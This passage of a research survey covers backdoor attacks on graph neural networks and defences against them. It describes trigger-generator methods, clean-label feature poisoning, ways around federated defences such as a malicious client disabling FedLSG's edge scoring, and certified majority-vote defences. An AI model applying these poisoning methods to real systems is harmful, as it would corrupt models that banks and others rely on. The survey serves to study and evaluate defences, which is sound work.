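Changing the features of neighbouring nodes also extends the possible damage to nodes further from the target. In a two-layer GNN, a trigger that covers the target's immediate neighbours can affect nodes three edges from the target. Yang, Chen and colleagues measure how much the trigger changes the attacker's own embeddings but not how many neighbouring nodes receive a wrong label.

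### Why clean labels make the attack harder

BVG is a clean-label attack because a passive party cannot change the labels. Clean-label attacks also matter in centralized training, where experts may label the data and an outsider may be able to add connections but not change labels.

Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) studied why attacks that normally relabel nodes do badly without relabelling in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*. When an attacker attaches a trigger to a node from another class and changes its label to the target class, the trigger best explains the new label. A node already in the target class has features and neighbours that fit its label, so the network can learn to predict the label without using the trigger.

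GTA, UGBA and DPGBA were each adapted to poison only nodes of the target class. On PubMed with 100 poisoned nodes, the attack success rate was 38% for GTA, 71% for UGBA and 64% for DPGBA. Raising the number of poisoned nodes to 300 changed none of these rates by more than half a percentage point, presumably because the network could fit the additional labels without the trigger too.

To test the explanation, they measured how often trigger nodes were among the three nodes that mattered most for a prediction. On Cora, the share was 21% for GTA, 42% for UGBA and 34% for DPGBA, so the clean part of the graph usually mattered more. They also proved a limit on the probability that a triggered node $v_i$ with true label $y_i$ receives the target label $y_t$:

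$$P\big(f(v_i) = y_t\big) \le 2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\deg_i (1-\gamma)^2\, \|\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i}\|^2}{2 d S^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of important nodes that belong to the trigger, $\deg_i$ is the number of edges node $i$ has, $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest size a feature can have, and $\mu$ is the average features of a class. The limit rises as the trigger becomes more important and falls as the node gains neighbours, which fits their explanation.

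For sparse graphs, though, the limit is too loose to rule anything out. Cora has 1,433 features, so the factor in front of the exponential is 2,866. Since no feature can exceed $S$ in size, the exponent for a node with three neighbours can't go below −6, even if $\gamma$ is zero. The limit is therefore at least about 7, but no probability can exceed 1. The measurements are better evidence for the explanation than the theorem is.

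### Making the model rely on the trigger

Zhang, Ma and Dai's own attack, Ba-Logic, is designed to make the trigger important to the prediction. The attacker can attach triggers to labeled training nodes of the target class but doesn't know the victim's GNN, and so works with a substitute model:

1. Select target-class nodes that a cleanly trained model is unsure about, since their own features explain their label less well.
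2. Train a generator that designs the features and edges of a trigger for each node.
3. Penalise the generator unless the trigger's importance exceeds that of the clean neighbours by a set margin.
4. Also penalise it if connected trigger nodes differ too much from one another or from the node they attach to.

Suppose the required margin is 0.2, the trigger has an importance of 0.3 and the clean neighbours together have 0.7. The trigger is 0.4 behind when it should be 0.2 ahead, so the penalty in step 3 is 0.6. The penalty falls to zero once the trigger leads by 0.2, which keeps the generator from increasing the trigger's importance further and reducing the model's accuracy.

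The table gives the ASR when the victim uses GCN. All the attacks leave the labels unchanged.

| Dataset | Random subgraph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | Ba-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18% | 32% | 68% | 60% | 99% |
| PubMed | 22% | 39% | 71% | 64% | 97% |
| Flickr | 0% | 48% | 66% | 70% | 100% |
| Arxiv | 0% | 37% | 70% | 59% | 98% |

Clean accuracy under Ba-Logic stayed within one point of its level without an attack, whereas each of the other four attacks lowered it by 3 to 4 points on Cora. Random subgraphs almost never led to the target label on Flickr and Arxiv, so ordinary errors can't explain the other attacks' success on those datasets. Some of Ba-Logic's success may still come from fitting triggers to a model rather than from poisoning it.

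Ba-Logic was slightly less effective against GNNs that sample only some of a node's neighbours. Zhang, Ma and Dai suggest that sampling dilutes the trigger, which is plausible because a trigger node has no effect when it isn't sampled.

Their finding that older attacks fail with clean labels applies mainly to triggers made of attached nodes. Xia and colleagues instead change a few features of the poisoned nodes themselves. They poison nodes that a substitute model classifies with low confidence, and choose which features to change using GraphLIME, which ranks features by their importance to a prediction. In central training on PubMed, the attack reached an ASR of 96.94% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. It reached 100% against GraphSAGE, perhaps because GraphSAGE processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours' and so dilutes them less.

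The values of the changed features also matter. In *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024), triggers made from the largest feature values in the target class worked better than triggers made from the smallest values or random ones. Changing more features also raised the ASR, with no clear effect on clean accuracy.

### Clean labels in a federation

The CFGBA attack applies the same idea to federated node classification. It needs only one malicious client and no trigger generator. The client uses GraphLIME to pick influential features, then sets them to fixed values on some of its target-class nodes without changing their labels. The reported ASR is above 96% in most tests on three standard datasets.

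Whether clean labels help such an attacker depends on who might inspect the data. A malicious client that controls its own dataset can change labels as easily as features, and the server receives neither. But if someone secretly tampers with a bank's customer records, the bank's staff might notice suspicious accounts labeled as ordinary. They would have less reason to question a correctly labeled ordinary account with a few unusual features.

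## Defences tested against these attacks

A federation can defend against a backdoor at three points: when the server combines the clients' updates, when the clients prepare their graphs for training, and when the server has a model that may already contain one.

### Reweighting the clients' updates

FoolsGold replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It assumes that honest clients have different data and therefore send different updates, while malicious clients with a shared goal all push the model in the same direction. Clients whose updates resemble each other therefore lose weight. The measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. With $u_i$ for the update of client $i$, a simple version of the rule is

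$$a_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(u_i, u_j), \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{\max_j a_j}$$

The score $a_i$ is low if any other client sent a similar update, and the division sets the highest weight to 1. The table shows this version applied to two invented federations of five clients.

| | Two malicious clients with similar updates | One malicious client unlike the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity, malicious / honest | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.7 |
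| Weight, malicious / honest | 0.125 / 1 | 1 / 0.375 |
| Malicious share of a plain average | 40% | 20% |
| Malicious share of the weighted average | 8% | 40% |

The rule works in the first federation and backfires in the second, where the honest clients are the ones that look alike.

Xu and colleagues argue that distributed attacks on graphs don't fit FoolsGold's assumption that malicious clients send similar updates. Each malicious client plants a different subgraph on random nodes, so their updates need not resemble each other the way they might when clients add neighbouring bars to images. They tested this by running FoolsGold with five clients on TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE and recording the weights it assigned. The last two columns of the table are based on those weights.

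| Attack | Weight of malicious clients | Weight of honest clients | Malicious share, plain average | Malicious share, FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBA | 1.00 each | 0.78 to 0.82 | 40% | 45% |
| CBA | 1.00 | 0.00 each | 20% | 100% |

In the DBA, FoolsGold slightly helped the attackers. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed about the same with GraphSAGE but rose with GAT, where clean accuracy also fell. On NCI1 and PROTEINS_full, the ASR of both attacks rose slightly.

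These weights show that the malicious updates did not resemble each other, but differences between the triggers may not be the reason. Four fifths of a malicious client's graphs are clean, and each client has its own mix of classes, so ordinary differences in the data could hide whatever the triggers have in common. The triggers may have a lot in common, since one local trigger often worked as well as the combined trigger. Running FoolsGold on malicious clients that share a trigger would help separate the effect of the triggers from that of the data.

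In the CBA, the four honest clients resembled one another more than the attacker, so FoolsGold gave the honest clients no weight and the attacker's model became the global model. With GraphSAGE, the ASR rose by about 20 points and clean accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The lost accuracy explains little of the rise in ASR, because 20 points of extra errors spread evenly over nine wrong labels would raise the ASR by only about 2 points.

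Xu and colleagues count this as a case of the attack evading the defence. But a backdoor attacker also wants the model to stay accurate, and here accuracy fell sharply. Anyone who checked the model would notice the drop, and the federation could go back to plain averaging. The result is better evidence against FoolsGold than for the attack, since the defence gave all the weight to one client that had done nothing to evade it. The backdoor may have had little to do with this. Any client with unusual enough data might have received all the weight, and Xu and colleagues describe no run with five honest clients that would rule this out.

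### The FLAME correction

The 2022 conference version of the same paper also reported that FLAME, a defence that suppresses or perturbs suspicious updates, did not work against the attack. Xu and colleagues withdrew this claim in a footnote to a later version, saying that their implementation of FLAME contained a mistake and that they had informed FLAME's authors. The corrected paper tests only FoolsGold and gives no new figures for FLAME, so it doesn't show how well FLAME works against the attack.

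The episode is a reason to be careful with any claim that a defence fails, because a broken implementation can produce a high ASR just as a defeated defence can. Mistakes in a defence's code usually weaken it, and researchers who expect their attack to succeed have little reason to look for them. To guard against this, researchers can run the same code on an attack that the defence is known to stop, or publish what the defence did internally, as Xu and colleagues did with FoolsGold's weights.

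Zhang, Wang and colleagues later compared both defences with their own method, MultiKD, on graph classification. Each cell gives the ASR without a defence, with FLAME and with FoolsGold.

| Dataset | Random subgraph | Motif | UGBA | Opt-GDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 24 / 25 / 29% | 78 / 9 / 15% | 74 / 8 / 13% | 82 / 12 / 16% |
| NCI1 | 32 / 23 / 22% | 68 / 11 / 11% | 89 / 14 / 11% | 80 / 58 / 86% |
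| DD | 31 / 8 / 15% | 65 / 13 / 21% | 99 / 15 / 13% | 79 / 78 / 76% |
| AIDS | 25 / 4 / 2% | 38 / 11 / 4% | 90 / 95 / 94% | 45 / 43 / 50% |

Both defences did much better here than expected from the experiments by Xu and colleagues. They greatly weakened the Motif attack on all four datasets and UGBA on three. On PROTEINS they had no effect on random subgraphs, but the 24% measured without a defence could be mostly ordinary errors, which a backdoor defence can't remove.

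Opt-GDBA was the hardest attack to stop and succeeded despite the defences on three datasets. Yang and colleagues designed its generator to use each client's index as an input, so that malicious clients produce different triggers. This may keep their updates dissimilar, but it doesn't explain why both defences worked on PROTEINS.

These comparisons also have weaknesses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't state what share of clients was malicious, which matters a lot for any defence that compares clients. FLAME was a rival to their own method, so they had no more reason than Xu and colleagues to look for bugs in it. For the Motif attack on NCI1, FLAME and FoolsGold have the same ASR and accuracy to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

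### Cleaning the graphs

The server never sees the clients' graphs, so the clients have to clean them. Nobody knows which clients have triggers in their data, so every client must apply the same cleaning, which removes genuine edges from honest clients' graphs.

*FedLSG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on node classification, with each graph divided among 20 clients and 60% of them attacked in every round. Prune deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. RIGBD drops edges at random and adds training meant to make the model robust. FedTGE (2025) leaves the graphs unchanged and reweights clients using an "energy" score intended to separate clean from poisoned samples. FedLSG is the paper's own defence. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

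| Attack and dataset | No defence | FedTGE | Prune | RIGBD | FedLSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, Citeseer | 92% | 35% | 83% | 22% | 6% |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 93% | 21% | 46% | 21% | 8% |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 87% | 28% | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| DPGBA, Arxiv | 95% | 46% | 60% | 43% | 30% |
| UGBA, Citeseer | 100% | 20% | 56% | 16% | 3% |
| UGBA, PubMed | 94% | 77% | 90% | 59% | 32% |
| UGBA, Flickr | 83% | 70% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
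| UGBA, Arxiv | 100% | 72% | 89% | 8% | 0.4% |

RIGBD was the strongest of the three older defences in most rows, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points. FedLSG stopped more attacks and kept accuracy within about 1.2 points of the undefended model. It works as follows:

1. Each client scores its edges by fixed rules. An edge is more suspicious if its two nodes have different features, belong to different communities or share few neighbours.
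2. The client turns the statistics of the most suspicious edges into short sentences, such as "This connection crosses community boundaries."
3. A small component, trained to imitate a full language model on the server, scores each description. The client combines this score with the one from the rules.
4. The client reduces the edge's weight in message passing instead of deleting the edge.
5. The server's language model compares descriptions of the clients' behaviour, and clients that look abnormal get less weight in the average.

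Reducing the weight of a suspected edge does less damage than deleting it if the edge is genuine. For example, if a genuine edge has a weight of 0.4 and a combined risk score of 0.5, and the maximum reduction is half, its new weight is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Prune would either leave the weight at 0.4 or remove the edge.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks that used random subgraphs. On Citeseer and PubMed, FedLSG reduced their success from about half the nodes to almost none. On Flickr and Arxiv, these attacks never succeeded even without a defence, so FedLSG's perfect scores there are not evidence that it works.

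It is unclear how much the language model contributes to the defence. A model with half a billion parameters held DPGBA's ASR on PubMed to 8.2%, compared with 7.3% for one with 14 billion. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that guidance from a language model matters more than the model's size. But much of the protection could come from the difference in architecture, since the undefended model is a GCN and FedLSG uses a modified attention network. They do report that removing the language component from the clients substantially raised the ASR of the attacks they tested, which is evidence that it contributes to the defence.

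The server's reweighting probably contributes less. FedLSG gives client $i$ the weight

$$w_i = 1 - \kappa\,(1 - \tau_i)\,\omega$$

before rescaling, where $\tau_i$ is the trust in the client, $\omega$ depends on the training round and $\kappa$ is the largest reduction allowed. The published settings include an "aggregation-level trust influence" of 0.08. If this is $\kappa$, even a client with no trust at all keeps 92% of its weight, and twelve such clients among 20 would still supply 58% of the average instead of 60%. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of attacked clients to 50 out of 50, and the ASR stayed low. With no honest clients left to favour, the protection must have come from the way the clients handled their edges.

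The defence depends on malicious clients running it. In the published algorithm, each client also computes its own weight for the average and uploads it. Relying on clients this way is reasonable if an attacker has corrupted a bank's records but can't change its software. An attacker who controls the software could turn off the edge scoring and upload a full-trust weight.

Some of the figures also conflict. FedLSG's ASR against UGBA on PubMed is 32% in the main results but 42% in a later comparison that appears to use the same setting. Zhou and colleagues name Gemma-4-12B as their language model, yet their main DPGBA results on PubMed and Arxiv exactly match those they list for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither conflict changes the overall conclusions, but the first is as large as some of the differences between defences.

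### Repairing the model

In fine-tuning, the simplest repair, the federation keeps training the model on clean graphs to try to remove its response to the trigger. Yang and colleagues tried this on Opt-GDBA with 200 extra rounds, which doubled the training on five of their six datasets. With triggers of three or four nodes, the ASR fell by at most 8 points in each of 36 settings. With five nodes and 30% of the clients malicious, it fell much further. The table gives the ASR before and after fine-tuning, with 30% of the clients malicious.

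| Dataset | Four-node trigger | Five-node trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 100% → 95% | 95% → 73% |
| MUTAG | 97% → 92% | 94% → 65% |
| PROTEINS | 94% → 92% | 96% → 65% |
| DD | 80% → 73% | 92% → 61% |
| COLLAB | 90% → 85% | 91% → 77% |
| RDT-M5K | 89% → 86% | 92% → 60% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor persists as long as the trigger is not large. Oddly, one more node makes a big difference on every dataset, and the backdoor fades most where the attack had the most malicious clients and the largest trigger. They don't explain these results. Perhaps the model learns a larger trigger as a separate rule, which later training can erase. A smaller fitted trigger may rely more on weaknesses also found in models trained without poisoned data. If so, some of the apparent persistence is not due to a backdoor.

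Even where fine-tuning helps, the federation needs enough clients that train on clean graphs. The experiment assumed that all poisoning had stopped, but an unidentified malicious client could keep poisoning throughout fine-tuning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid relying on the clients by having the server do the repair. Their MultiKD, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate others. The server needs a small set of clean, labeled graphs, and in every round it does the following:

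1. It averages the clients' models as usual. The averaged model becomes the student, and each client's model becomes a teacher.
2. It runs the clean graphs through the student and all the teachers, and records which nodes each layer responds to most.
3. It trains the student to match the teachers' patterns of response, to match how those patterns relate from one layer to the next, and to predict the correct labels.
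4. It sends the repaired student to the clients as the new global model.

The response to a node $v$ is the sum of the squares of the numbers in its representation:

$$A(v) = \sum_j \big(h_v^{(j)}\big)^2$$

Three nodes with the representations (1, 2), (0, 1) and (3, 0) score 5, 1 and 9. The server then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 0, −1.2 and 1.2. The student therefore learns how much each node matters relative to the others, regardless of the overall size of the scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call these scores attention maps, though a GNN doesn't need an attention mechanism to have them.

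MultiKD keeps malicious teachers and has the server learn from them on clean graphs. A backdoored model behaves almost normally on these graphs because they don't activate the trigger. Ordinary training on the labels would also avoid the trigger, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that this is not enough on its own. They give no figures for it. They tested MultiKD's other two parts separately and found an ASR between 14% and 43% on three datasets with only one part, and between 0.5% and 7% with both.

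MultiKD was tested against random subgraphs, Motif, UGBA and Opt-GDBA, with GCN as the default model. The abstract gives an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 8% and a utility loss of at most 5%, but the detailed results slightly exceed both limits. The ASR for random subgraphs was still low, but it reached 8.6% on NCI1 and 9.7% in a test with uneven data, where accuracy also fell by 6.3 points in UGBA runs. Opt-GDBA, which mostly defeated FLAME and FoolsGold, stayed below 7% on all four datasets.

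Some of the attack success rates are lower than a successful repair should produce. NCI1 has two labels of almost equal size. Under Opt-GDBA, the repaired model classified 69% of clean graphs correctly, so if its errors were evenly spread, it would give the target label to about 31% of clean graphs from the other class. But it gave that label to only 0.1% of the triggered ones. Either the trigger now makes the model less likely to predict the target label, or the model now rarely predicts that label for any graph. If it never wrongly gave a clean graph the target label, all its errors would be in the target class, and it would classify only about 39% of that class correctly. Reporting accuracy for each class would show whether this happened. On AIDS, where accuracy was 96% or more, the low success rates are easier to believe.

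The server's clean data was just 5% of the test set, about 11 graphs on PROTEINS and 41 on NCI1, and the ASR on NCI1 changed only slightly when this share varied from 1% to 9%. A group of banks could probably agree on a few dozen labeled examples. They might find it harder to let the server inspect each bank's model separately, which FLAME and FoolsGold also require. Many federations use encryption so that the server receives only the average of the models, which would stop all three defences from working in their usual form.

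### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail once the attacker adapts to it. Yang and colleagues argue that adaptive attackers can always break empirical defences, meaning those without a mathematical guarantee. They cite earlier research for this claim and did not adapt Opt-GDBA to any defence themselves. The table lists the attacks used to test each federated defence and what the defence requires.

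| Defence | Attacks in the tests | Did the attacker adapt to it? | What the server or federation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | Random-trigger DBA and CBA; Motif, UGBA, Opt-GDBA | No | Each client's update |
| FLAME | Random subgraph, Motif, UGBA, Opt-GDBA | No | Each client's update |
| Fine-tuning | Opt-GDBA | No | Clients that train only on clean graphs |
| MultiKD | Random subgraph, Motif, UGBA, Opt-GDBA | No | Each client's model and some clean, labeled graphs |
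| FedLSG | Random subgraph, UGBA, DPGBA | Yes, with UGBA and DPGBA | A full language model, and clients that run their part of the defence |

Zhou and colleagues gave their adaptive attackers full knowledge of FedLSG, including the language model and the way it combines scores. The attackers then optimised the UGBA and DPGBA triggers against the defended model instead of an ordinary GNN. The ASR rose slightly, but FedLSG still did better than most other defences did against non-adaptive attackers. This is the best evidence from adaptive attacks for any of the federated defences here. However, the attackers changed only their triggers and still ran the client's part of the defence honestly, so the test did not cover tampering with that part, which may be the easiest way around FedLSG.

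MultiKD gives an adaptive attacker an obvious target, because every malicious client's model is also a teacher. An attacker who controls that model's training might try to influence what the student learns even from clean graphs. An attacker who can only corrupt the data would have less control over this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested neither case.

A defence that attackers can evade is still useful if evading it weakens the attack in some other way. In the central experiments of *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, for example, adaptive attackers had to choose between a high ASR and an accurate model. If a federated defence forced the same choice, an effective backdoor would lower the model's accuracy, which the server can detect without seeing anyone's data. Measuring this trade-off requires reporting the highest ASR an adaptive attacker can reach at each level of accuracy loss, which none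 of the federated tests does.

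## A defence with a mathematical guarantee

Yang and colleagues also developed a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no trigger up to a certain size can change the prediction. The defender applies it at test time, to a model that may already contain a backdoor. The defender divides each graph into pieces, classifies each piece and takes a majority vote. A small trigger reaches only a few pieces, so it can change only a few votes.

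### Why one change costs at most one vote

The defender chooses a number of subgraphs, $T$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take each node's identifier, such as an account number, and put it through a hash function. The result looks random but is always the same for the same identifier. Its remainder after division by $T$ assigns the node to one of $T$ groups.
2. Join the identifiers of each edge's two nodes, hash the result and assign the edge to a group in the same way.
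3. Build one subgraph per group. Each subgraph contains all the nodes, but only its own group's edges and node features. The other nodes' features become zero.
4. Classify every subgraph with the same model. The label with the most votes wins, and a fixed order of the labels settles ties.

Suppose accounts A, B, C and D are numbered 1 to 4 and form a line, and $T$ is 3. In place of a real hash function, the defender joins the two account numbers of each edge, divides the result by 3 and adds one to the remainder. Edge C–D becomes 34, which leaves a remainder of 1, so it goes into subgraph 2.

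| Subgraph | Accounts with features | Edges | Edges after the attacker adds A–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A–B | A–B |
| 2 | A, D | C–D | C–D |
| 3 | B | B–C | B–C, A–D |

The new edge becomes 14 and goes into subgraph 3. The other two subgraphs are unchanged, so the model must give them the same labels as before, whatever it learned in training. Deleting an edge also affects only one subgraph. So does changing any number of a node's features, because they appear in only one subgraph.

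This argument may not hold when the features depend on the edges. If an account's feature is its number of edges, adding one edge also changes the features of the two accounts it connects and could affect three votes. The defender can avoid this by recalculating the feature within each subgraph.

### The bound

The largest number of changes that provably cannot alter the result is

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbf{1}[y \text{ before } z] - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

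where $T_y$ is the number of votes for the winning label $y$ and $T_z$ is the number for the runner-up $z$. The term $\mathbf{1}[y \text{ before } z]$ is 1 if $y$ wins ties and 0 if it doesn't, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. Each added or deleted edge counts as one change, as does each node with altered features.

With 30 subgraphs and a vote of 22 for $y$ to 8 for $z$, the lead is 14. Each vote that moves from $y$ to $z$ reduces the lead by two, so seven changes could produce a tie at 15 to 15. The bound is therefore seven if ties favour $y$ and six otherwise.

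A second theorem shows that this bound is tight, so no larger one can be proved from the votes alone. For any larger number of changes, some classifier with the same votes on the original graph would misclassify the changed graph. In the example with ties favouring $y$, eight changes could turn a 22 to 8 vote into 14 to 16. They might not change the actual model's prediction, because several could fall in the same subgraph or leave its vote unchanged. To prove a larger bound, the defender would need to know more about how the model responds to changes.

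The table shows how many changes a trigger can make if it can rewire its nodes and alter their features.

| Nodes in the trigger | Edges it can change | Node features it can change | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Even a unanimous vote among 30 subgraphs gives a bound of at most 15 changes, so it can't cover every six-node trigger. Even 50 subgraphs cover at most 25 changes, which is too few for the random triggers of Xu and colleagues, whose global trigger has about 36 edges with three malicious clients on NCI1.

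A bank can also apply the bound to a graph that may already contain a trigger. If the votes give a bound of seven and the attacker made no more than seven changes, the original graph would have received the same label. But a large trigger could produce a wide voting margin for the target label, so a wide margin doesn't prove that a graph is clean.

### How many graphs the guarantee protects

Certified accuracy at $m$ changes is the share of test graphs that the vote labels correctly with a bound of at least $m$. Suppose the correct label wins 29 to 1, 22 to 8 and 16 to 14 on three graphs and loses 12 to 18 on a fourth. If ties go against the correct label, the certified accuracy is 75% at zero changes, 50% at five and 25% at ten.

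Yang and colleagues measured certified accuracy on models trained under Opt-GDBA, their attack with fitted triggers. They used 100 test graphs from each dataset except MUTAG, where they used all 63. On BITCOIN, certified accuracy at 13 changes was 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50, compared with a normal accuracy of 73%. More subgraphs help because the correct label needs a smaller share of the votes to withstand 13 changes: at least 38 of 50, compared with 28 of 30.

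A useless model could do about as well, even though these figures seem impressive for BITCOIN graphs, which average only about 15 nodes and 14 edges. The test set contains equal numbers of licit and illicit transactions, so if a model labelled everything licit, every vote would be unanimous and its certified accuracy would be about 50% at 13 changes.

The average BITCOIN graph has only 14 edges and 15 nodes. When the defender spreads the edges and node features over 30 subgraphs, about 11 subgraphs receive neither an edge nor a feature. With 50 subgraphs, about 28 are empty in this sense. A graph's empty subgraphs are all identical, so they get the same vote. If the code follows the published description, the 28 empty subgraphs are a majority on their own, and the prediction depends only on how many nodes the graph has. Separate figures for licit and illicit transactions would show how much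 this inflates the certified accuracy. The problem should not arise on COLLAB, where each of 30 subgraphs has about 78 edges.

In some cases, certified accuracy stayed close to normal accuracy even at 20 changes. But on MUTAG and PROTEINS, it was far below the normal accuracy of 74% and 73%. Yang and colleagues explain that the model had trained only on whole graphs, so it classified too few of the subgraphs correctly.

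Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on subgraphs. Honest clients made five subgraphs from each training graph, gave them the graph's label and continued training. Certified accuracy rose considerably on BITCOIN, MUTAG and PROTEINS but fell on DD, COLLAB and RDT-M5K. They suggest that the model has difficulty assigning the same label to a large, dense graph and its small, sparse subgraphs. Size probably matters more than density, because nodes in RDT-M5K and MUTAG both have about 2.2 neighbours on average, but RDT-M5K graphs have 208 nodes and MUTAG graphs have 18.

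### What a certified backdoor accuracy of zero covers

Yang and colleagues also report a certified backdoor accuracy of 0 on all six datasets and conclude that the defence completely breaks their attack. To get this figure, they took triggered graphs that had already fooled the undefended model, applied the defence's vote to them and counted how many still received the target label. The theorem behind the figure adds little, since it only says that a graph receives the target label only if that label wins the vote. The vote involves no randomness, so the result is certain for these graphs, but it guarantees nothing about other graphs or triggers.

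The tests are still good evidence that the defence works against Opt-GDBA in its current form. No triggered graph kept the target label, whatever the number of subgraphs, share of malicious clients or trigger size tested. Among graphs that were classified correctly without the trigger, the vote restored the right label for 92% on RDT-M5K, 96% on COLLAB and 100% on the other four datasets.

The zeros and the 100% figures also show that these tests can hardly have included graphs from the target class. A triggered graph from that class would have received either the target label, raising the backdoor accuracy above zero, or a wrong label, lowering the 100%. So on a dataset with two labels, a vote that never chose the target label would also have scored 0 and 100%. These results don't settle which graphs Yang and colleagues counted when they measured the attack itself.

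Opt-GDBA's triggers were designed for whole graphs. An attacker who knew about the vote could try to make the model respond to fragments of a trigger, so that more subgraphs voted for the target label. Yang and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so their figure of 0 does not cover one.

The guarantee for clean graphs covers this attacker because the defender calculates the bound from the finished model's votes. If a graph has a bound of seven, no seven changes can alter its label, however the attacker influenced training. The guarantee also covers adversarial examples. Rewriting 500 features on each of four accounts counts as only four changes.

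However, the attacker could narrow the margins during training, so fewer graphs would have a useful bound. The certified accuracies of 44% and 58% come from models trained under the Opt-GDBA attack, and an attack aimed at the vote might lower them. In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang (2025) acknowledge this weakness in a similar defence they designed for clean models.

### Renumbered and added nodes

The proof assumes that the nodes keep their identifiers. Suppose A and B swap numbers in the four-account example, while the graph stays the same. Edge B–C is then numbered 13 instead of 23 and moves from subgraph 3 to subgraph 2. A's features move to subgraph 3 and B's to subgraph 2. Two of the three votes could change, although the attacker has made no change that counts towards the bound. Renumbering a larger graph could rearrange almost every subgraph.

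Whether an attacker can do this depends on who assigns the identifiers. A launderer can't renumber a bank's existing accounts, but the atoms in a molecule have no natural order, so whoever prepares the file can choose one. The defender could rank the atoms, for example by their number of bonds, but a single new bond could then change many ranks. Yang and colleagues require the division to be independent of the graph's structure and features, because an attacker might otherwise learn to exploit it.

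Li and Wang note a related problem with programs. An attacker can rewrite a program so that many nodes get new numbers without changing what the program does. They raise this problem for methods that compare two programs. It could also affect their own tests on single programs, where each node is a code statement, if the numbering follows the order of the statements.

New nodes are a separate problem because every subgraph in Yang and colleagues' division contains all the nodes. A new node therefore appears in every subgraph, and it can affect the readout for the whole graph even without edges or features. Suppose each such node adds 0.2 to the readout and the prediction changes at 3.5. An empty subgraph with 15 nodes scores 3.0. Three new nodes would raise the score to 3.6, so they could change the vote of every empty subgraph at once.

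The guarantee therefore covers only changes to the edges and features of existing nodes. This is a serious gap for fraud detection, where opening an account may be easier than altering someone else's transfers.

One remedy is to delete the nodes without edges from each subgraph, as Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) do in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*. A new node with five edges then appears in at most five subgraphs. Li and Wang limit the effect of a new node further by treating each edge as two one-way edges and keeping all of a node's outgoing edges in one subgraph. For graph classification, they also remove every node that belongs to another group. A new node can then change at most one vote, however many edges it has.

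With this division, Li and Wang certified about 60% of test graphs against ten changes, and some against as many as 25. They trained on subgraphs as well as whole graphs, which multiplied training time by roughly the number of subgraphs.

### Random samples instead of a fixed division

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced random-subgraph triggers in 2021, had already adapted a certificate called randomized subsampling to graphs. The defender makes 100 random copies of the test graph, classifies them and takes a majority vote. Each copy keeps only the edges between a random 10% of node pairs. The guarantee covers only changes to edges and holds with 99.9% confidence.

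If an attacker changes $R$ node pairs, a random copy misses all of them with a probability of about $0.9^R$. The label is certified if, approximately,

$$0.9^R > 1.5 - \underline{p}$$

where $\underline{p}$ is a cautious estimate of the probability that a random copy receives the winning label. Even if all 100 copies agree, $\underline{p}$ is only 0.933 at this confidence level, so the right-hand side is 0.567 and $R$ can be at most five. A four-node trigger can change six pairs. With these settings, the guarantee therefore never covers a trigger with more than three nodes.

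Zhang and colleagues tested much larger triggers on Twitter graphs. Against a 13-node trigger, the defence lowered the attack success rate by 39 percentage points and accuracy by two. Against a 19-node trigger, it lowered the success rate by less than one point. The improvement against the smaller trigger was an experimental result and does not follow from the guarantee.

Subsampling also required training the model on subsampled graphs. When the model trained only on whole graphs, the vote had a clean accuracy of 43% and the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered Twitter graphs. Training on subsampled graphs raised clean accuracy to 69% and lowered the attack's success rate to 35%. In a federation, the clients would have to do this training.

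### Certifying the training data

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers poisoned training data rather than a changed test graph. They divide every training graph into $S$ subgraphs, train a separate classifier on each group of subgraphs and let the classifiers vote. A changed edge in the training data affects only one classifier. If the winning margin is large enough, the outcome is provably the same as with clean training data.

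Such a proof for a graph with a trigger would show that the poisoning did not affect the graph's label. If the label were still wrong, the cause would have to be an ordinary error or an adversarial change to the graph.

The difficulty is that changes add up over the whole training set. In the earlier example of a bank with 200 graphs, the attacker poisoned 20. If each trigger added six edges, the attacker would make 120 changes in total. For the guarantee to cover them, the defence would need at least 240 classifiers, even if they all voted the same way.

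Relabelling is a bigger obstacle because one false label can affect all the classifiers. Every training graph contributes a subgraph to every classifier, and each subgraph carries the graph's label. Li and colleagues' threat model includes changes to edges, nodes and features but not to labels. Their guarantee therefore doesn't apply to attacks such as Opt-GDBA that relabel the graphs they poison, though it could apply to a clean-label attack that makes few changes.
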